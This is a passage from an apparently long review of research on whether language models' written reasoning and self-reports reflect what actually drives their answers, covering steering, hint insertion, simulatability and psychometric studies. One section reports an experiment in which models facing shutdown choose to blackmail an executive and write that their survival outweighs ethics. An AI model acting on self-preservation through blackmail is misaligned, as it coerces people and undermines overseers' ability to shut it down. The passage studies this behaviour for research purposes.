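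| Magistral-Small | 26.1 | 7.0 | 45.4 |
| All models | 50.3 | 28.1 | 70.2 |

Most failures came from inconsistency after the flawed argument was inserted. Often the model dropped the argument without saying so and returned to its own answer. Inconsistency was less common in the normal outputs, which are what raters in a support check would see. The raters would therefore approve most of these outputs, although about half of the cases fail the full test.

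OpenAI's o3 identified the stance of each piece of text. Eight graduate students checked it on 1,035 decisions, and its stance labels scored .952 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed and mistaken labels. It was right 93.8 percent of the time about whether the model had pointed out a flaw. These results are good evidence that o3 read the texts as people do, but they don't show that the three conditions amount to faithfulness, and there is reason to doubt that they do. A model that spots the planted error, explains it and keeps its original answer is consistent and has done what a careful reasoner would do, but it fails under the definition because neither stance has changed.

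The insertions may also be unlike anything the model would have written, because o3 wrote them too. Macar and colleagues tested whether this matters, using a fictional scenario in which an AI system is about to be shut down and can blackmail the executive responsible. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical objections. Sentences written by hand or taken from elsewhere hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had generated at the same point had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail. Some of the low scores in *RFEval* may therefore come from models ignoring text unlike their own.

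In the same scenario, the models sometimes wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Macar and colleagues removed these sentences and regenerated the rest until the idea no longer came back. The decision to blackmail hardly changed. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect on it. Most readers would have concluded from the statement about survival that the model valued its own survival and acted on that value. The experiment doesn't support the claim that the model acted on that value, though the researchers don't rule out that self-preservation operates inside the model in some way the text doesn't reveal.

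### Changing the model's internal state

While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) looked for a pattern in these numbers that accompanies agreement. They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option". The model supported about half of the statements and opposed the rest. They calculated the direction along which its activations varied most. A statement's place along this direction correlated at .892 with the model's decision.

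To steer the model, they added a multiple of that direction to its activations while it was writing:

new activations = old activations + a × direction

A positive value of a pushes the model towards support, and a negative value pushes it towards opposition. The researchers rescaled the steering strength to run from −1 to 1, covering a range in which stronger steering kept moving the model's answers in the same direction.

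They then asked the model to "critically evaluate" 30 debatable statements, such as "Aliens have visited Earth", and to give its reasoning followed by a one-sentence conclusion. Steering shifted the stance of both, but it shifted the conclusion more (a slope of 0.785) than the reasoning (0.467). Comparing the two slopes is safer than converting them into points, because some other slopes in the paper are too large for the scale its methods section describes.

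The steered reasoning often remained good. An LLM judge classed reasoning as "sound" if its facts were right and led logically to the conclusion. By that standard, 20 of the 30 responses (66.7 percent) were sound at full strength towards opposition, and 11 of the 30 (36.7 percent) at full strength towards support. The gap isn't surprising, because the statements include conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, which are easier to argue against than for with true facts.

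Even more responses would pass a support check than these percentages suggest. Reasoning with false or one-sided facts didn't count as sound, but it could still lead logically to the conclusion, which is all a support check tests. Raters might catch some responses in which the conclusion had moved further than the reasoning, but they would have no reason to reject the rest.

Two experts rated the stance of 30 responses on a 1-to-7 scale and agreed almost perfectly, with an ICC of .96 for the conclusion and .988 for the reasoning. The paper doesn't state how strongly those responses had been steered. In a check of 120 responses from two other models, two-thirds of them from strongly steered runs, two experts agreed on more than 94 percent of their ratings of facts, logic and structure.

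Raters can agree fully about a stance that experimenters induced because they are judging which position the text takes, and that is just as clear whatever caused it. Nothing in a steered paragraph shows that someone altered the model's activations. In this respect, the experiment is a cleaner version of the control with assigned answers, because the prompt contains no instruction to defend a side, and such an instruction might make the defence sound half-hearted.

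### Did steering change the position?

One could object that steering changed the model's position and that the raters read the new position correctly. If a drug makes someone support car bans, they still support them while the drug lasts. If a position is a disposition, and the steered model would support bans in its ratings, advice and essays, it is hard to deny that it has that position while the steering continues.

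Other results in the paper suggest that the steering changed something more general. The same direction made the model judge news headlines as more positive. It also affected the model's answers about simple facts. A model steered towards a false claim would write that "i" comes before "h" to conclude that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary. This looks more like a readiness to agree with whatever the prompt states than a change of position, and it resembles the habit of mild agreement that could explain both of the invented car-ban ratings.

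The raters' agreement can't show whether steering changed the model's position on cars or its readiness to agree, but also testing the model on the reversed statement would help. If steering changed its position, it should agree more with banning cars from the centre and less with keeping the centre open to them. If it agrees more with both statements, steering changed its readiness to agree.

Steering also shifted answers on the alphabet task when the model had to answer before explaining. The stated reasons therefore weren't needed for the effect, though they may have added to it when the model gave them before its answer.

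Lu and colleagues show that a model can write a coherent case for a stance that its reasoning didn't produce. They found similar effects in eight models, but they induced them by altering the models' activations, which developers don't normally do in the models they release. The study therefore doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Training a model to argue well

A rater's approval might still be useful if good arguments tended to come with good judgement. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) tested this by training a small model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue better. For each of 156 moral dilemmas extracted from classic novels, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical theory, then picked the better argument in every pair. Training rewarded the arguments that won.

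Before training, the researchers checked the model's judgements against people's ratings of 15,000 pairs of arguments. In about a third of the pairs, the model's verdict was a tie or changed when the order of the arguments was reversed. In the rest, its verdict matched people's ratings 78.5 percent of the time, and 93.3 percent where people's preference was strongest. The reward was therefore a fair stand-in for human opinion about which arguments are good.

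| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places, in ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice that avoids being direct | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model used "must" and "should" much more, made fewer concessions and gave steadier verdicts, but its judgement didn't improve. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the most readily available premise, which is the one in the user's prompt.

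The steadier verdicts and the lower accuracy come from different tests, so the study doesn't show that the same decisions became both more stable and more often wrong. The drop in accuracy is small, and each fable has only one accepted moral. The researchers also ran each version of the training only once, on one small model. No person rated the trained model's arguments, and people might have found its new style overbearing.

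Still, whenever developers reward a model for arguments that readers rate highly, later high ratings are weaker evidence of anything besides the arguments' appeal to readers, because the training selected for them. This study rewarded only the visible answer, not the reasoning the model wrote beforehand, and the share of wording common to the two fell by 35 percent. When the researchers rewarded both, the share rose by 4 percent. Shared wording is a poor measure of faithfulness, but the result suggests that training only the visible justification may make it a less faithful account of the reasoning behind the verdict.

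### Questions without a correct answer

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and factual questions. The hint test doesn't need a correct answer, since it only compares a model's responses with and without the hint. But when the question is about values, a hint can be a good reason to change the answer. If the prompt mentions that disabled residents oppose the car ban, a model that lowers its rating may be responding sensibly, although its stated reasoning should still include their opposition as a reason.

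A fairer test uses changes that could not matter morally, such as moving the instructions. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, this flipped many verdicts, and the four reasoning models tested were also sensitive to such changes. An explanation would be unlikely to include the fact that the instructions came in a separate message as a reason for blaming the narrator, so a reader could not tell from it that this had affected the verdict.

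Value questions also make a hidden influence harder to spot. A model that gets a wrong answer in arithmetic has usually made a mistake somewhere, which a careful reader might find. But a model can move from a 4 to a 2 on car bans without making a mistake, because there are respectable arguments for both. This would explain why Kim and Flanigan more often found the nudge inside the reasoning on moral questions. It also affects how to interpret the higher *RFEval* scores for legal decisions. Han and colleagues suggest that such tasks allow several defensible lines of argument, so a model can follow an inserted argument to its conclusion without contradicting itself. That is consistent with the reasoning having influence, but it also means the model can be led to either side and remain coherent.

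The experiment closest to a value question with no correct answer concerns job applications. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a candidate, changing only the name on the résumé to suggest, for example, a Black woman or a White man. For eight applications on which the model's decision varied, they generated 500 pieces of reasoning per version, then grouped similar sentences and measured how each group affected the decision. Sentences that called the candidate overqualified, for instance, made an interview less likely.

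On average, differences in which sentences appeared in the reasoning could account for 77.5 percent of the name's effect, though the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight applications. Such biases are almost never mentioned in the reasoning. A recruiter who read that a candidate was overqualified would therefore see a relevant reason that probably did influence the decision, but she couldn't tell that the model was more likely to produce that reason for one name than for another.

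Written reasoning is most likely to determine a model's answer when the model can't reach the answer without writing out the steps, as in a long calculation or a complicated plan. A model can rate a familiar subject from 1 to 5 without such steps, and its rating may be almost fixed before it writes a word. The reasoning is more likely to affect the rating when a case has unusual facts or several competing conditions.

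For the car-ban paragraph, a researcher could first ask the model many times for the rating alone and compare those ratings with the ones it gives after reasoning. If the two sets differ, she could remove the point about buses, let the model write the rest itself, and discard continuations in which the point returns. If a 5 then becomes more common, the point about buses was lowering the rating. She would still have to vary the rest of the prompt to find out why the model raised that point.

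## Comparisons with the AI's other answers and its behaviour

If the car-ban paragraph shows why the model gave a 4, someone who has read it should be able to guess how the model will rate related statements. Researchers can test this by comparing a reader's guesses with the model's answers to altered questions, without looking inside the model or editing its reasoning.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

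*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this property *counterfactual simulatability*. The counterfactuals are the altered questions, and the reader simulates the model by predicting how it would answer them. In the paper's example, a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would then expect the model to say that penguins can fly, and if it doesn't, the explanation has misled her.

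Their main measure is *precision*:

precision = correct predictions / altered questions to which the explanation implies an answer

Questions on which the explanation implies nothing drop out. A second measure, *generality*, is higher when the remaining questions differ more from one another.

Precision doesn't show whether the explanation helped, because the reader might have made the same predictions from the model's answer alone. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore tests the predictor twice, first with the original question, the model's answer and the altered question, and then with the explanation as well. The difference in accuracy shows how much the explanation helped.

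Here are four altered versions of the car-ban statement, with invented ratings:

| Altered statement | Prediction from the 4 alone | Prediction with the paragraph | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A city with excellent buses should ban private cars from its centre | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| A city should ban private cars from its centre, with no exemptions | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| A city should ban private cars from its centre on weekdays | 4 | 4 | 4 |
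| A city should keep its centre open to private cars | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The reader gets two out of four predictions right in both phases, so precision stays at 50 percent and the paragraph did not improve her accuracy overall. It helped her with the buses but misled her about the exemptions. Suppose the model had instead explained that it usually gives a 4 to proposals about city policy. She would have predicted a 4 every time and been right three times. Raters would approve the paragraph and reject that sentence as a reason, even though the sentence predicts the model's ratings better.

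Chen and colleagues found evidence that people's approval of an AI's explanation does not show how well it lets them predict the AI's other answers. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explain their answers to factual yes-or-no questions and their choices between two replies to a post. Language models wrote altered versions of the questions, and three people used the explanation to infer how the model would answer each one. On the factual questions, their inferences matched the model's answers about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. This precision did not correlate with how factually correct and coherent people found the explanations. GPT-4, for instance, explained sensibly that a bacon sandwich is hard to find in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority countries rarely eat pork, but then denied that pork belly is hard to find there.

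If, as this result suggests, plausible explanations predict no better than implausible ones, a rater's approval is no evidence that the same considerations would lead the model to similar answers elsewhere. But the models are old, and readers often disagreed about what an explanation implied. Their agreement (kappa) was .504 on the factual questions and .265 on the choices between replies, so readers may have caused some of the wrong predictions.

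Having readers predict the model's other answers was much better at exposing explanations for assigned answers. Chen and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and made it explain the wrong answer. Readers predicted correctly 83.4 percent of the time from its ordinary explanations and 38.2 percent of the time from its explanations of wrong answers. The gap would probably be smaller for a question about a car ban, because the model could defend an answer of 2 without making a false claim that it would abandon when the question changed.

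Later studies also tested how well judges predicted without an explanation, and their results conflict. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations improved predictions by both people and LLM judges. The average gain was about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one, which already predicted fairly well without explanations. Explanations written after the answer helped slightly more than reasoning written before it.

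Some of the weaker judge's gain may have come from guessing more often. On one set of yes-or-no questions, its accuracy without explanations was only 40.5 percent, presumably because it could decline to answer. An explanation that merely persuaded it to answer would have raised its score.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations helped predict the behaviour of every model it tested. It also reports that models explain themselves with information that an outside observer doesn't have. Nisbett and Wilson required this advantage before they would count a person's report as self-knowledge.

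*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such benefit for two Qwen models. Five predictors, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, did no better with the models' explanations than without them. Explanations from trained versions of the two models helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The paper suggests that its tasks may differ from those in the study that found a benefit. Explanations therefore seem to help on some tasks and not others, so researchers would have to test them on political questions to find out whether they help there.

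They could also run it on free text. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that an explanation can be useful if it narrows the range of likely outputs, even if nobody can predict the exact wording. The car-ban paragraph should let a reader predict that the model's advice to a mayor will mention buses.

### How 25 models describe themselves and how they behave

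*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) makes a more distant comparison, between what models say about themselves and what they do in conversation. Earlier studies had used personality tests written for people, so their results might have failed to match behaviour because human traits describe language models badly.

Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers. Of these, 240 were statements to rate from 1 to 5, and 60 were scenarios with four options. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, in separate conversations. Contreras then used factor analysis, which groups items whose scores rise and fall together, to find five traits in the answers to the statements. He kept 100 statements to measure these traits.

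The questionnaire was excellent by the usual standards. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the items for one trait agree, was at least .93 for every trait. Each half of the runs also produced the same five groups.

To observe behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests that invited the traits without requiring them, and collected five replies to each from every model, 2,500 in all. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the replies on the same five traits, but none rated replies from its own developer's models. A group of 151 people gave 906 ratings to a sample of 300 replies. The correlations in the table show how closely the three measures agreed on the ranking and spacing of the 25 models.

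| Trait | A model with a high score | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user, structures its replies, engages | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | Keeps to the request, withholds judgement | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | Is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | Is original, confident, opinionated | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
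| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | | .09 | .13 | .51 |

People and judges saw similar differences between the models, but the models' own descriptions hardly reflected them. The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was .09 (95 percent confidence interval −.07 to .18). Noise in the human ratings alone doesn't explain this low figure, because Spearman's formula gives a maximum of between .55 and .78 for these correlations.

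Models' descriptions of themselves differ most clearly from people's ratings on guardedness. Human ratings were most reliable for this trait and agreed best with the judges' ratings, so the models evidently differ in caution. But Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it much more guarded than average.

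Verbosity was a partial exception, but the confidence interval still included zero, and models that described themselves as verbose barely wrote more words (a correlation of .12). The judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at .87, compared with .44 for people's ratings, so length seems to have influenced the judges' ratings much more.

The problem may be the questionnaire format rather than self-description itself. The statements and scenarios were supposed to measure the same tendencies, but the models' rankings on the two were unrelated (an average correlation of −.067). Contreras accepts that a survey prompt may bring out a persona that is absent from ordinary conversation.

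These traits are habits of behaviour, not moral or political positions, so the results may not carry over. A model that reports a tendency to add disclaimers is describing itself and can be wrong, whereas one that rates a car ban 4 is expressing a view about cars and may well express the same view to a mayor. For positions too, though, a score can be almost perfectly repeatable, and people and LLM judges can agree about a model's behaviour, without the score predicting that behaviour.

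### What one common factor would imply

On responsiveness, self-reports correlated at .53 with the judges' ratings but only .18 with people's. To see whether this is odd, suppose that a single underlying factor explains all three correlations, so that each measure reflects the factor plus its own independent error. Let a, b and c be the correlations of the factor with self-report, the judges' ratings and people's ratings, none of them negative. Then:

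self-report and judges = a × b = .53

people and judges = b × c = .59

self-report and people = a × c

Multiplying the first two gives b² × (a × c). Since b² can't exceed 1, a × c must be at least as large as the product:

a × c ≥ .53 × .59 ≈ .31

Contreras gives the bound as .32, from unrounded values, and the observed correlation of .18 falls below it.

Unreliable human ratings wouldn't account for the shortfall, because they would lower c and so reduce both sides of the inequality in the same proportion. Noise in the judges' ratings would make the shortfall larger, because the bound of .31 assumes that the judges measure the factor perfectly. If b were .8, a single factor would imply a correlation of about .49 between self-reports and people's ratings. So if the three correlations are accurate, self-reports and LLM judges' ratings reflect something that people's ratings don't, perhaps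 an idea of how a good assistant sounds. Self-reports and judges' ratings still correlated at .67 when Contreras controlled for length, formatting and use of exclamation marks, so differences in these don't explain the agreement.

But 25 models are too few to estimate the correlations that accurately. The interval for the .18 runs from −.21 to .46, which includes the bound. The interval for the shortfall of about .14 runs from .36 below the bound to .07 above it. A direct test of whether self-reports correlate more closely with judges than with people gave p = .042, uncorrected for testing several traits. Some of the models also share a developer, so they provide less independent evidence than 25 unrelated models would.

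Even if this is only a possibility, it matters to researchers who use only LLM judges to check the scores models give themselves. They would have seen the .53 and concluded that the models' reports of their own responsiveness were reasonably sound.

### When self-reports predict behaviour

Three other studies found that questionnaires are a poor guide to what models do. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to studying moral positions, because it measured values such as power and hedonism as well as personality. The researchers gave eight open-weight models standard questionnaires, then calculated the probability each model assigned to pre-written replies to real requests for advice and opinions. An earlier study with 681 people had shown which values and traits each reply expresses.

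A model's values came out in similar orders on two values questionnaires, with an average correlation of .74. Those rankings correlated at only about .3 with the rankings based on its replies. People's questionnaire answers, however, did help predict which replies they identified with, so the two methods measure related things.

Song and colleagues suspect that models recognise what a questionnaire item is about and give the socially desirable response. When they reworded the items to make the subject less obvious, the models' answers became less consistent. Their method restricts each model to replies that someone else wrote, so it shows which of those replies the model favours but not what it would have written itself.

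Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, turned questionnaire statements into general rules for advising people. They then built 2,262 dilemmas in which one action follows a rule and another goes against it, and let the models write their own advice. All 25 models rated themselves below 4 out of 7 on impulsiveness, but in dilemmas that divided human readers, most models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

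Those two figures don't necessarily conflict, since a generally cautious adviser might still recommend acting at once in most of a set of dilemmas where waiting has serious drawbacks. It is harder to explain away the other result, that the models' self-reports on a given trait often failed to predict which models would show more of it in their advice.

In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried to ensure that their scenarios measured the right traits by keeping only the 11 in which people's decisions correlated with their answers to a personality questionnaire. For each model, they averaged the squared difference between its self-report and its decisions over five traits, with both scored from 1 to 5. This gap was 0.445 for people and 1.541 for the largest Qwen3 model tested. GPT-5.4 scored the decisions, and its scores were within one level of human ratings for 98.5 percent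 of a sample, so misread decisions are unlikely to explain the large gaps.

A small gap between a model's self-reports and its decisions can also be misleading. Qwen3-1.7B had a gap of 0.189, smaller than people's, because both its self-reports and its decisions stayed near the middle of the scale. A model that rated every traffic policy 3 and gave every mayor noncommittal advice would look just as consistent.

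Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, argue that much of this research used the wrong questions. Even in people, broad personality traits only weakly predict particular actions. What someone says they intend to do in a specific situation is a much better predictor. The researchers therefore asked models, for example, whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game. Eleven models answered such questions and did four tasks, either in the same conversation or in separate ones.

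| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one setting and in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy (giving in to social pressure) | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

Broad personality traits predicted almost nothing on the first three tasks, with correlations of at most .07 even in the same conversation. The specific questions had an average correlation of .40 on those tasks, which is within the usual range for people.

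However, a questionnaire can affect the behaviour it is meant to predict when both are in the same conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a policy tend to adopt it. For sycophancy, behaviour no longer matched the questionnaire answers when the questionnaire was in a separate conversation. A researcher who asks a model to rate the car ban and then to advise a mayor in the same chat could mistake the effect of the first question for a stable position.

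The more strongly a model said it intended to avoid bias, the more implicit bias it showed. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as a success for their theory, which predicts it, but anyone who took the self-reports at face value would have expected the opposite.

Across all tasks, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link in separate conversations. Assigning the models personas made their self-reports steadier but didn't restore the link in any of the others. The disagreement with the earlier studies is therefore narrower than it first appears, and part of what remains comes from the comparisons they made:

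| Study | Self-report | Behaviour | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contreras | Chatbot habits | Replies to 20 requests | One model with another |
| Song and colleagues | Values and personality | Probabilities of pre-written replies | One value or trait with another, within a model |
| Taubenfeld and colleagues | Rules for giving advice | Advice in dilemmas | One model with another |
| Yang and colleagues | Personality | Decisions in 11 scenarios | A model's self-report with its own decisions |
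| Kocielnik and colleagues | Intentions for a specific task | Four tasks | A model with itself under different settings |

Kocielnik and colleagues ran each model under 54 combinations of settings, such as temperature and system prompt, and tested whether its behaviour changed along with its self-report. Contreras tested whether models that describe themselves as more guarded than others actually are. Both could be right, because a model's self-reports can track changes in its own behaviour even if different models' self-reports are biased in different ways and so can't show which model is more guarded.

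These results support basing political scores on specific questions asked in separate conversations. A rating of one city's traffic plan is more likely than a left–right score from dozens of broad statements to predict the model's advice on that plan.

### Models with known positions

In all these studies, researchers had to infer what the models were really like from other fallible measures. They can avoid this by giving a model a position themselves and checking whether the test detects it.

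A review of the Animal Harm Benchmark took this approach. The benchmark consists of 26 questions, such as whether fish feel pain, or what to consider in a business proposal for a cricket protein bar. An LLM judge marks a model's replies against criteria such as moral consideration for animals. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score is supposed to mean less risk to animals.

The reviewer tested five versions of Qwen3-32B. One was unaltered, one was instructed to be an antispeciesist (someone who rejects discrimination by species), and one was instructed to be an orthodox Cartesian dualist (a follower of Descartes, who regarded animals as machines). The reviewer trained the other two to answer as the model had when instructed, but without an instruction.

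| Version of the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Instructed dualist | 0.56 |
| Trained dualist | Nearly the same as the unaltered model |
| Unaltered | 0.79 |
| Trained antispeciesist | 0.82 |
| Instructed antispeciesist | 0.84 |

The benchmark ranked the versions correctly and even detected the slight effect of training, but its scale is harder to interpret. The unaltered model praised a pigskin jacket without raising any concern for the pig, yet its score of 0.79 is about four-fifths of the way from the lowest version's score to the highest. A reader who saw only that score would probably think the model more considerate than it is.

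The reviewer had first read each version's replies to 12 other prompts to check whether it expressed its intended position. The training towards dualism had not made the model reliably worse for animals, so the reviewer treated that version as roughly equivalent to the unaltered one. The test therefore distinguishes at most four positions. It also covers only one model, and each version's 20 scores come from the same 26 questions, so the small differences might not appear with different questions.

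Reading the replies was essential because instructions can backfire. When the reviewer told the model it was a speciesist chatbot, the model tended to show somewhat more concern for animals, presumably because the word "speciesist" drew attention to the ethical issue. Human readers are well suited to this check because they only have to judge whether the text expresses the position the researcher tried to produce.

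Researchers could test a measure of positions on car bans in the same way, by checking whether it can distinguish a model instructed to support bans from one instructed to oppose them. A measure that can't do this would be useless, but passing the test wouldn't rule out misjudging an unaltered model, whose position is likely to be less pronounced.

### Tests with the same label

Another outside check is whether tests meant to measure the same thing rank models in the same order. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapts Campbell and Fiske's method to check this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. None of the benchmarks measured political positions, but 39 concerned safety, including bias, ethics and refusals.

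Desai and colleagues dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or gave unreliable rankings. Among the rest, they found that safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated weakly, and some correlations for bias and refusal were close to zero or negative. Two tests of "bias" can therefore give different results for which model is more biased.

Scoring methods affected the rankings too. Desai and colleagues estimated how strongly a shared concept and a shared scoring format each predicted similar rankings across benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. When they treated multiple choice, exact matching and LLM judges as separate formats, format had about twice the effect of concept (0.275 against 0.138). When they distinguished only between LLM judges and everything else, the effect of format rose to 0.526, and a shared concept no longer predicted greater similarity.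 Two political tests that both use LLM judges might likewise agree partly because of the judges.

A benchmark can also measure something other than what its name suggests. In an item from BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. The models' ranking by accuracy on BBQ was closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks.

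These benchmarks could correlate weakly even if each is well made. A word like "bias" may cover several distinct properties, and Desai and colleagues assigned many of the shared labels themselves, sometimes broadly. A model could also favour car bans but oppose higher fuel taxes, so two sound tests of environmental politics could give different results.

The labels were better supported where designers had specified a contrast. Refusal benchmarks reward models for declining harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would look very safe on those tests alone. Over-refusal benchmarks penalise models for declining harmless requests. Models that did well on refusal benchmarks tended to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks. OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, also ranked models much more like other over-refusal benchmarks did than like tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.
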